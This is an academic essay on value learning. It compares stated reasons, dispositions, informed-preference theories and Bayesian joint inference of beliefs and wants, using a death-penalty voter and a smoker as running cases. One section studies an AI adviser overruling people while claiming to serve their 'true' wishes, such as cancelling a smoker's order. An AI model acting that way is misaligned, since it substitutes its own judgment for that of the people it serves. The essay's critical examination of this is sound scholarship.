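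The view also works for people who explain themselves badly. A farmer who cannot say why she won't sell a particular field may refuse every price, agree to swap it for the field next door, but refuse the swap if she would lose the path to the river. A stranger would learn quite a lot about what she wants from her answers to a few offers like these.

### Two ways to look for what would change a mind

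Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008) offers a procedure for testing whether a stated reason is the real one. If someone would still reject a proposal after the problem they named was solved, that problem was not their true rejection, and the next step is to look for what else is holding them back. The question was practical for Yudkowsky because he could have spent years earning a PhD to satisfy his critics and still not won them over.

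He expects true rejections to be hard to find. When two reasonable people still disagree after a first exchange, he suggests, the source is probably something hard to communicate or expose, such as an intuition they can't put into words, a pattern learned from experience, an attitude picked up from their profession, or habit. He therefore recommends asking the question mainly of yourself. Asking others is fair if you do it humbly, but in his experience conversations go bad quickly once people start to psychoanalyse each other in public.

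*Double crux* is a procedure for two people who disagree. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs reasoning workshops, taught it, and Duncan Sabien described it in *Double Crux* (2016). A *crux* for a belief is another belief that, if it turned out to be false, would make you give up the first. The two people make their disagreement specific, and each lists the cruxes of their own position. They then compare lists to find a double crux, a claim they disagree about that would change either person's mind if that person turned out to be wrong about it. Before investigating it, each tries to imagine vividly that the other is right about it, and checks for any remaining reluctance to switch.

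Suppose Ben and his friend try this on the repeal measure. Ben imagines that executions prevent no murders and finds he would still vote against repeal, so deterrence is not a crux for him. He then imagines that one in twenty of the people the state executes is innocent, and finds he would vote for repeal. His friend, who believes the courts make such mistakes, says she could accept the death penalty if the courts almost never made them. The error rate is their double crux, so they can read about wrongful convictions instead of sending each other studies of the murder rate.

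These procedures help a value learner choose better questions. Sabien's instruction to inhabit the other side's view is a sensible precaution against quick answers, but Ben's report afterwards is still a prediction about himself. The search for a crux can also find nothing when someone has several reasons, each sufficient on its own. And neither procedure determines whether the adviser should respect what it finds, which matters a good deal if the finding is mere habit.

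### Habit and prejudice

Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, describes a custom that survived for centuries even though it killed children. In parts of southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many mothers never breastfed. The proportion differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. Villagers could presumably see that fewer babies died elsewhere, yet they kept to the local practice. A few mothers may have had good reason to, since one woman who moved to Bavaria from the north faced condemnation and threats for breastfeeding her children. But Grüne-Yanoff argues that most mothers never deliberated about it and did what the women around them did.

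The parents had a stable disposition to feed infants in the customary way, and evidence that should have mattered had little effect on it. They grieved when their children died, but an adviser that inferred their values from that disposition would have to conclude that they cared more about the custom than about their children's lives.

A defender of the dispositional view would say that this adviser considered one disposition and ignored the rest. If Grüne-Yanoff is right about imitation, these mothers would have breastfed had their neighbours done so, which means they followed the custom only because their neighbours did. Their grief for their children was also a disposition. Asking more counterfactual questions would have shown that these parents wanted their babies to live and had copied a practice that killed them.

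I think this answers the objection that the dispositional view cannot tell a habit from a value, but it leaves the adviser with two conflicting dispositions and no rule for choosing between them. One possible rule is to ask which disposition the person would rather have. This rule could draw on *Rational Fools*, in which Sen proposed replacing the single preference ordering with a structure that includes rankings of rankings. A mother who followed the custom, for example, might rank her own life below one in which she put her baby's safety first.

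Prejudice is harder to deal with because some people are content with theirs. An employer might be proud that he would reject immigrant applicants whatever he learned about their work. His disposition passes every test so far, and the dispositional view describes him accurately. An adviser should still refuse to help him screen applicants because of what he would do to them, and can see this without knowing anything more about what he wants.

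Ben's case is less clear. He has said only that he would favour executions even if they deterred no one, and that support could come from a conviction about justice or a habit he picked up at home. The adviser can try to tell which by varying other facts. If Ben would spare a murderer who was fifteen, insane or severely provoked, then his support depends on how much blame the murderer bears, as a belief about what people deserve should. If none of these facts changes his view, and it weakens only when his friends change their minds, he is more like the Bavarian mothers.

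## The case for what people would want if they knew the facts

An adviser could try to resolve the Bavarian mothers' conflict by asking what they would have wanted if they had fully understood what the custom was doing to their babies. The answer would be their *informed preference*, which is what a person would want with true beliefs and sound reasoning. People who favour this approach treat stated reasons and present dispositions as evidence, but neither as conclusive.

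The best case for this view is de Font-Reaulx's imagined smoker, who smokes only because she believes it does her almost no harm. She says she wants cigarettes and buys them every day. An adviser that ordered them for her would follow both her words and her choices, but would help her towards an illness she wants to avoid. Ben is a harder case, because he knows about the deterrence study and still wants executions. Whether his support counts as an informed preference depends on what else he would have to know, and on whether anything besides his beliefs needs correcting.

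### Manifest and true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who defined the good of society by what its members prefer, so he had to explain why nobody has a duty to help people satisfy plainly foolish wants. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguished people's *manifest* preferences from their *true* ones. Manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotions that hinder rational choice at the time. True preferences are the ones they would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

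Harsanyi held that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone is that person's own wants, not an outside standard such as pleasure. He called this principle preference autonomy. If cigarettes are bad for a smoker, then, it must be because smoking conflicts with her own deeper preferences, and it does, because she wants to stay healthy. She has a manifest preference for smoking and a true preference against it.

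Ben knows the relevant fact about deterrence, but he could still fail to meet Harsanyi's other conditions. If he is furious about a murder in his town, his vote may not express his true preference even if everything he believes is correct. Even a true preference may not count towards the good of society, because Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences in a separate step. Harsanyi could use that step to deal with the employer who is proud of rejecting immigrants.

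### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a test of desires that used only facts and logic, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence the process through personal prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation exercises, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would not.

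Repetition and vividness matter for people who already know the risks of smoking. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds sixty too far away to worry about. Under Brandt's procedure, he would repeatedly imagine the illness and the fear, perhaps just before a party where friends will offer him cigarettes. If this would make his desire to start smoking fade, Brandt counts the desire as irrational. For de Font-Reaulx's smoker, just learning the fact would change her decision, although she might still like the taste.

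Brandt was mainly interested in intrinsic desires, which he defined as those that would persist if the person put probable consequences out of mind. Most of Ben's support for the death penalty seems to be of this kind. He might spend a month going over the deterrence study every evening, picturing executions that save nobody, and still want murderers executed. If his desire would also survive the other relevant facts, it is rational on Brandt's test even though the reason he gave for it was false, because the test applies to the desire and not to his argument for it.

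The other relevant facts could still change the result. Ben told his friend that he would vote for repeal if one in twenty of the people the state executes were innocent. If that is the true rate, he would stop supporting the state's death penalty once he knew it, though he might still believe that murderers deserve to die.

A value can pass Brandt's test even if the person's argument for it is bad, which seems reasonable because people are often poor at explaining what they care about. But the test also passes desires that no argument could change. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and wrote that "by my definition these qualify as rational". Sennett objects that this would make the desires of many alcoholics and compulsive eaters rational, however well they understood the damage.

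Sennett suggests that dividing desires into three kinds might be more natural. Irrational desires would change when a person learned the facts, rational ones would arise from the facts or grow stronger, and non-rational ones would stay the same. Ben's support for executions that deter nobody might then be non-rational. That label would be more useful to a value learner than Brandt's, because it would not imply that the facts supported Ben's view when they had only left it unchanged.

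### Railton's better-informed adviser

What people would want if they knew the facts is sometimes a poor guide to what is good for them now. A smoker who knew everything about her lungs would have no wish to see a doctor to learn about them, but the actual smoker would do well to make an appointment. Philosophers use the term "conditional fallacy" for, roughly, the mistake of judging what is good for someone by what they would want in circumstances that would themselves change what is good for them.

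Peter Railton designed his theory to avoid this problem. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage of his 1986 article "Moral Realism". In it, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about A's own body, mind, history and circumstances, and the laws of nature that bear on them. He calls the resulting person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual situation. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton calls what A+ would choose for A "objective interests" and holds that they do not depend on anyone's opinion.

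The smoker's A+ might want her to stop tomorrow. But if A+ knew from her history that she would relapse within a week of stopping and never try again, A+ might want her to cut down first. Railton's version is especially practical for an adviser because an adviser has to help people as they are.

Railton's idea fits Ben less well, because Railton meant it as a theory of a person's non-moral good, roughly what makes a life go well for the person living it. Ben+ might want Ben to take up milder opinions because his daughter has stopped visiting. That could be good advice about his family, but it wouldn't show how he wants the state to punish murderers. To use Railton's idea in the referendum, the adviser would have to ask how Ben+ would want Ben to vote in light of everything Ben cares about, including justice. Ben+ would not mention deterrence, but might well share Ben's view of what murderers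 deserve.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an informed-preference theory as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI with the power to shape humanity's future. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, even though he has decided on box A.

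Extending this from one man's boxes to the whole species takes a much longer condition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for if:

- they knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- they thought faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better;
- they were more the people they wished they were;
- they had grown up farther together, so that the prediction includes what they would learn from one another.

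The AI would rely on these predictions only where they converge and where different people's wishes agree. How it extrapolated and interpreted those wishes would also depend on what people wanted. Yudkowsky thinks a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement here does not mean a majority vote.

The smoker needs only the first of the four changes. Ben may need the third, which Yudkowsky illustrates with another story about Fred. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that this explanation is a rationalization. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and would be horrified by his decision if his hatred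 faded. The false explanation alone would not be enough to exclude it.

Suppose the adviser discovered that anger explains most of Ben's support for the death penalty. Ben's volition might favor repeal if he thinks anger has no place in sentencing and wishes he felt less of it, but it might not if he thinks a decent person ought to be angry at murderers. Brandt's test could treat both versions of Ben alike, because in either case his anger might persist whatever facts he learned.

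Yudkowsky also describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short for the smoker, who would agree as soon as she heard the facts, and longer for Ben if he would need years of argument to give up his anger. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if the state abolished executions but be appalled if it carried one out.

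### Whether full information gives one answer

All four theories assume that a well-informed person would want something definite. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this assumption is unworkable in a theory of what makes a life go well. To compare two lives properly, an informed self may need to know what each is like from the inside. If it lives one after the other and keeps its memories, the first life interferes with its experience of the second. Nobody who remembers twenty years in Paris can experience village life as a woman who has never left the village does. If it instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all its memories at the end, it will have a verdict from inside each life but no obvious way to combine them.

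The philosopher Connie Rosati made two related objections in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One is that people may not care about what their informed selves care about. A tactless woman who lists her friends' faults would need empathy to understand how much she hurts them, so her informed self must have it. But if the woman herself has no empathy, that self's wishes may mean nothing to her. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

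Rosati's other objection is about choices that would change who we are, such as whether to become more or less sensitive to other people. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own, and therefore no basis for preferring either.

Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments show such an adviser to be puzzling but not impossible, and that they affect only theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could instead ask what she would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing. Rosati also complains that the stronger theories ignore the kind of person someone would like to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends them by counting personal ideals among that person's motives. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*,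 gives four readings of Railton's theory and rejects three, partly because an informed self could not want you to have an irrational desire.

Norlin's reply is probably enough for an adviser dealing with the smoker, who needs to learn one fact and does not have to compare every life she could lead. It helps less with Ben. He might read the letters of condemned men before or after the testimony of victims' families. Either way he would have the same information, but whichever he read first could colour his view of the other. If so, the question of what he would want if he knew the facts has two answers.

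The adviser could let Ben choose how to inform himself, but he may have no settled view about that, or he may choose readings that support what he already thinks. It could instead ask a better-informed Ben to choose, but each possible version of him would probably approve of the process that produced him. Ben may also be torn between retribution and mercy in a way that more facts wouldn't resolve.

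One response is to hope that most sensible ways of informing Ben would lead to similar results. On some questions they probably would, since almost any version of the smoker would want to avoid lung cancer. Where the results differ, the adviser can treat Ben's possible future selves as a panel whose members disagree. Ben can listen to them, but he has to decide which of them to become, and his decision will help determine his values.

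### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach relies on a doubtful picture of the mind. They criticise fellow economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, this imagines a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists they criticise explain errors by the psychology of the shell, but assume that the agent inside is rational and never say how its mind works.

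In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug and were deciding whether to sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the cash, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from the experiment whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

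In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but that does not show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the correct choice.

The same difficulty arises with Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable state of mind. Ben might strongly favour executions after reading about a murder, and have doubts after reading about an innocent man's release from death row. Someone who believes in retribution could object to treating his calm preference as the true one, on the grounds that a man who feels nothing about a murder has failed to take it in. Choosing which mood is suitable may therefore settle whether Ben counts as favouring executions.

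Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. Energy companies often sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest. It is safe to assume that they would rather pay less, so their choices can be compared with an objective ranking of the tariffs by final price. De Font-Reaulx's smoker is much like these customers, because she has a goal and is wrong about how to achieve it. A smoker who understands the risks and loves cigarettes anyway is more like the worker choosing a Mars bar.

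A defender of informed preferences could therefore restrict the method to correcting factual errors about how to get what one wants. The method would still cover the smoker, Fred's diamond and Ann's support for the death penalty. It would give no further guidance about Ben once he had the facts, so an adviser would have to rely on Ben's reasons and dispositions.

### Overruling people in their own name

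An AI that claimed to know what people would want could use the claim to ignore what they do want. Infante and colleagues explain that this can be hard to notice because, unlike a parent who openly limits a two-year-old's chocolate, someone who calls an adult's choice a mistake can overrule it while claiming to follow the adult's own judgment. An adviser might cancel the smoker's order and tell her it had done what she really wanted.

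However, someone can accept a theory about what people would want without thinking it is permissible to impose it on them. Infante and colleagues note that Hausman endorses reconstructing people's preferences to measure their welfare, but has serious reservations about policies that nudge people towards those reconstructed preferences.

Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks machines with extraordinary powers should defer less to stated wishes. In his view, giving Fred a genie that warned him a wish was dangerous but granted it on his orders would be little better than shooting him.

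To limit overreach, Yudkowsky proposes that an AI give predictions about people's distant future selves much more weight as warnings than as instructions. The AI might hold back because people would later regret what it was about to do, but it would need far stronger evidence before doing something they could not yet understand. If the predictions became too chaotic, it should wait, consult a programmer or shut itself down safely. Later in the essay, he no longer treats his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before acting as a necessary part of its initial design, but as something it might adopt.

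Ben's adviser is much closer to a well-informed friend than to a genie, so the stricter rule seems appropriate. The adviser should tell the smoker about the risks before ordering her cigarettes, and she will probably cancel the order herself. Ben has heard about the deterrence study and still opposes repeal. The adviser may predict that five years of reflection would change his mind, and it can tell him so, but it should not report his vote as a vote for repeal. If the state would execute people in the meantime, that may be a reason to argue with him or even refuse to help his campaign, but it is not evidence that he agrees with repeal.

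## The case for modelling a value together with the beliefs behind it

Ben says that executions deter murder, and that he would favour them even if they didn't. An adviser could treat both remarks as evidence about one set of connected values and beliefs, recognising that either could mislead and that neither is itself his preference. People who trust stated reasons rely on the first remark, while people who trust dispositions rely on the second.

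To work this way, the adviser needs a method for writing down the connections and another for inferring them from what Ben says and does.

### How one value depends on another

De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had a chance to show it, and he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, feels the same way. He inferred this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy, rather than from seeing how the cousin behaves around scorpions. Music services can predict what a listener will like from the habits of millions of others, but such statistics don't help with events that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx thinks an AI should instead infer a person's values from their other values, as he did with the cousin.

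He writes the total value of an outcome *o* as:

*V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)*

Here *r(o)* is the intrinsic value of *o*, and the sum runs over the other outcomes *x* that *o* makes more or less likely. Impact is the difference between what the person expects with *o* and what they expect without it:

*Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]*

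The probabilities are the person's own, even if they are wrong.

For example, suppose Miriam gets vaccinated to avoid the flu, and having the flu counts as −100 for her and avoiding it as 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. She therefore expects −10 without the vaccine and −4 with it, so its impact is 6. If the needle itself counts as −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her overall, and she makes an appointment. If she were already immune, the vaccine wouldn't change her chances, and its value would fall to −1. The same would happen if she came to believe, wrongly, that the vaccine was useless. Either way, she would dislike the flu as much as before.

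The probabilities have to describe what *o* would bring about. If Ann hears that a state carries out many executions, she may guess that it already had many murders, but that is no reason to think that executions cause murders. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends imagining an intervention that makes *o* happen without changing our view of what came before it. The sum also has to include only the direct effects of *o*, because *V(x)* already includes whatever *x* leads to, and adding those later effects would count them twice.

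Ann values the death penalty at 6, only because she thinks it deters crime. Suppose she values a safer state at 60 and thinks executions raise the chance of one by 0.1. If she also thinks hiring more detectives would raise it by 0.2, hiring them is worth 12 to her. The adviser can then predict that she would give up executions to pay for more detectives, even if she has never voted on detectives.

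The formula also shows that Ben's 1 for deterrence is ambiguous. He may care less than Ann about preventing murders, or he may care just as much but doubt that executions prevent many. He is likely to be enthusiastic about detectives only in the second case.

His other 5 points can be divided further. Ben said he would vote for repeal if one in twenty of the people the state executes were innocent. Suppose he gives 6 points to murderers getting what they deserve and takes off 1 for the risk of killing the innocent, because he thinks one executed prisoner in a hundred is innocent. If he came to think it was one in twenty, he would take off 5. His total, including the point for deterrence, would fall from 6 to 2, below the 4 he gives life imprisonment. An adviser that had recorded all 5 points as intrinsic would not have predicted this change.

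De Font-Reaulx supports his account with neuroscience that explains motivation in terms of expected-value calculations. This does not by itself show that people's political opinions fit together in the same way. Ann may never have connected executions with detectives, and may feel no enthusiasm for them even though the formula implies that she should feel enthusiastic about detectives.

### What a utility function leaves out

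A utility function for Miriam might assign 5 to being vaccinated and 100 to avoiding the flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that these numbers don't show that she values the vaccine *because* she wants to avoid the flu. A man who enjoyed injections for their own sake, thought they did nothing for his health and also disliked the flu could have the same two numbers.

The omission leads to mistakes. An inverse reinforcement learning system that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then predict that she would want the vaccine even if she were immune, and it would have no basis for predicting that she would rather not share a lift with a coughing colleague.

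A defender of utility functions could reply that we should assign numbers only to what Miriam wants for its own sake, store her beliefs separately, and calculate everything else. That would work, and de Font-Reaulx's formula does much the same. But it is hard to tell from behaviour how much of it comes from belief and how much from desire.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain how large this difficulty is in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. By their count, in a problem with ten situations and two possible acts in each, a complete record of behaviour contains 10 independent numbers, while the person's wants, beliefs and patience amount to 211 unknowns. Many reward functions therefore fit the record equally well. It makes no difference which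 one a system picks as long as acts have the same consequences, but once the consequences change, the reward functions can predict different behaviour, just as Ann and Ben vote alike until deterrence fails.

Researchers fill the gap with assumptions. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, so they only have to infer what people want. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players that did the reverse. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the direction of each serve to infer which serves the server believed work.

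Neither assumption fits Ben's case, because nobody knows how executions affect the murder rate, and the adviser is trying to discover what Ben wants.

### Inferring wants and beliefs together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers wants, false beliefs and weaknesses at the same time. Its input is the route a cartoon character takes through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The program compares many possible characters, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed route, and gives more weight to those more likely to take it.

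In one episode, the character takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. He may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route. But there is also a noodle shop, which is closed, and he may have set out for noodles without knowing that. What the program infers about his taste for noodles depends on what it assumes he believed. If he thought the shop was open, his route suggests that he likes noodles; otherwise, it is no evidence about his taste for them.

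The researchers asked volunteers to explain two such walks, and the volunteers and the program agreed on the three most plausible explanations of each. In another test, 50 people saw a character eat doughnuts on two occasions and go to the vegetarian café on one, taking the longer route to avoid temptation. Of these volunteers, 54% thought he preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A method that counted visits would conclude that he preferred doughnuts.

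The volunteers were almost evenly split, so this is modest support. The experiments show only that the program interprets cartoon characters roughly as people do, and people could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

Ben's adviser has his words as well as his votes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating both in the same way, as choices from a set of options. Someone who tells a robot "Do not go into the water" could have said something else. A robot that stood still would be obeying the instruction, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Even switching the robot off is a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. In each case:

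*P(choice | wants) ∝ exp(β × value of what the choice leads to)*

The number β measures how reliably people choose what serves their wants. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best option when it is large. Each kind of evidence can have its own β, so a system could give someone's votes more weight than their remarks, or less.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that combines words and actions in this way. It helps a person build something without having seen the target. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible target, and the robot revises a single estimate of the target as the person adds pieces, removes them or sends messages.

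When his friend asked for a reason, Ben could have said that murderers deserve to die, but he said that executions deter murder. His choice is some evidence that deterrence matters to him. It is weaker evidence if he thinks his friend would find talk of retribution bloodthirsty.

### Weighing Ben's two remarks

Suppose the adviser starts with even odds on whether Ben's support for the death penalty rests on deterrence. If it does, he is likely to mention deterrence when someone asks for his reason, say with probability 0.8. If it doesn't, he might still mention it because it sounds respectable, with probability 0.4. (All these numbers are invented.)

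Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "rests on deterrence" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for "does not". The first figure is two-thirds of the total, so the adviser should now be 67% confident that his support rests on deterrence.

Then Ben says he would keep his view anyway. He would say this with probability 0.3 if his support did rest on deterrence, because he might misjudge himself or want to sound firm, and with probability 0.9 if it did not. Multiplying again gives 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.20 and 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the adviser's confidence that Ben's support rests on deterrence falls to 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%.

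The second remark changes the probability more because it is three times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other, while the first is only twice as likely. Other assumptions about reliability give very different answers. The table shows the probability, after both remarks, that Ben's support rests on deterrence. Each pair of numbers gives the probability of a remark if his support rests on deterrence, then its probability if it does not.

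| | "I'd keep it anyway" is uninformative (0.9, 0.9) | Fairly reliable (0.3, 0.9) | Very reliable (0.05, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated reason is uninformative (0.8, 0.8)** | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| **Fairly reliable (0.8, 0.4)** | 67% | 40% | 10% |
| **Very reliable (0.8, 0.1)** | 89% | 73% | 31% |

Someone who trusts only stated reasons belongs in the bottom left corner, and someone who trusts only dispositions belongs in the top right. They therefore disagree partly about how often each kind of remark is accurate, which psychologists can measure.

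Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two remarks are independent once we know what Ben's support rests on. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine different kinds of evidence. The assumption is doubtful here because both remarks come from one man in one conversation. Suppose that people who cite deterrence without depending on it tend to want to seem open to evidence. They would be less willing than others to say that evidence wouldn't move them, perhaps with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. The adviser's confidence would then be 50%, the same as before it heard either remark.

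The 40% measures the adviser's uncertainty and does not mean that two-fifths of Ben's support rests on deterrence. To estimate his actual mixture, the adviser would have to assign probabilities to many possible splits, such as 6 + 0, 5 + 1 and 0 + 6. The calculation would be longer but would work the same way.

It can also use its uncertainty to choose what to ask next. Jeon and colleagues recommend the kind of question expected to reveal the most. Asking Ben whether he is against murder wouldn't help, because he would say yes on either hypothesis. Asking whether he would give up executions to pay for detectives would be more useful.

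### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

Every number in the table depends on an assumption about how Ben's wants lead to his words. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can justify such an assumption by itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, *R*, and a *planner*, the process that turns wants into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce a *policy*, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They suppose that the observer already knows the entire policy. An observer of Ben would therefore know how he would vote after any study and how he would answer any question. The observer still has to divide the policy into a reward function and a planner, and any reward function will fit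 if the planner is strange enough.

Take Ben's vote to keep the death penalty:

| Ben's planner | Score for keeping it | Score for repeal | His vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher score | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower score | −1 | 0 | Keep |
| Fixed: votes to keep it whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Keep |

The rational Ben wants the death penalty. The anti-rational Ben has the opposite reward function, −*R*, and reliably does what he least wants. The third Ben wants nothing and just votes for the death penalty. An AI trying to give Ben what he wants would defend the death penalty for the first, work against it for the second and have nothing to do for the third.

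The AI could serve Ben's values very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out, using a result from research on corrupted reward signals, that whatever the AI does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall. Ben's behaviour can't rule that function out.

The same problem has more believable versions than the anti-rational Ben. Perhaps Ben cares only about saving lives and is too stubborn to give up a view he has defended for twenty years. Perhaps Ann loves executions for their own sake, but experts intimidate her, so she gives way whenever one publishes a study. These descriptions could fit everything Ben and Ann would ever do, and they reverse the adviser's account of which of them cares about deterrence.

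Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that this doesn't help, for the following reasons:

- Any combination of planner and wants produces the policy, since a program only has to run the planner on the wants. Describing the policy therefore takes little more code than describing the simplest combination.
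- Once a program has the policy, a few more instructions turn it into "a fixed planner that follows this policy, with no wants". That explanation is therefore among the simplest.
- Two minus signs turn a rational Ben who wants executions into an anti-rational Ben who wants repeal, so the two programs are almost the same length.
- A sensible account of Ben would probably be longer, because it would have to include detailed facts about his biases. People who have just seen an irrelevant number, for instance, let it influence what they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

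The last claim is a conjecture. If Ben's brain contains something like wants and a planner, describing them might be the shortest way to describe his behaviour. But the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ben wants executions or repeal.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that if a programmer excluded the anti-rational and fixed planners by hand, others would take their place, such as one that is fixed in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

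The problem is worse for a value learner than for a scientist. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares value learning with physics, where two theories that always give the same predictions are equally useful. The adviser could also predict Ben's vote with either *R* or −*R*, but it has to help him too, and the two reward functions call for opposite kinds of help.

### Why asking Ben does not settle it

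The adviser cannot settle what Ben wants by asking him, because Ben's policy includes everything he would say. An anti-rational Ben would say he wanted executions for the same reason that he voted for them, and a fixed Ben would say so without wanting anything. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares the problem to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should rely on for correct information.

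Giving the system a library of psychology would not be enough either, because a system with no concept of a preference could treat each book as more human behaviour to predict. Jeon and colleagues' method can learn preferences from speech because they assume that people tend to choose words that serve their wants. That is an assumption about the planner, and we can't prove it from the words alone.

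Another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples suggests that examining the person's brain might help. Alice is playing poker and has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she calls. Two opposite motives could explain her decision. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those two cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them.

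If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would reveal her motive, provided the part labelled "card estimate" really did estimate her chances from the cards. A brain has no labels, so researchers would have to work out what each part represented.

Most people have no trouble telling what their friends want. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, attributes this to empathy. Evolution has given people similar ways of interpreting one another, so they make much the same assumptions without noticing. He concludes that "Ben wants executions" is an interpretation of Ben, not a fact about the world. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that Ben's behaviour doesn't determine what he wants. Facts about his feelings or his brain might still determine it.

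### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs *normative assumptions*, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, and the data can't supply them.

Two modest assumptions would help Ben's adviser a good deal. If it assumes that people mostly act to get what they want, it can dismiss the anti-rational Ben and the Ben who wants nothing. If it also assumes that people are more likely to say something sincerely when it is true, it has a reason to make 0.8 larger than 0.4 and 0.9 larger than 0.3. Experiments must determine how much larger, but experimenters will rely on similar assumptions to interpret their results.

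In Armstrong's optimistic scenario for teaching such assumptions to an AI, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, which lets the system interpret everything else people have written on the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to be enough. The moral concern with purity, for example, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A system might then classify the labelled examples correctly and get everything else wrong. Today's language models produce text about bias and preference that is much like what people write, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models can identify which of Ben's values depends on which fact.

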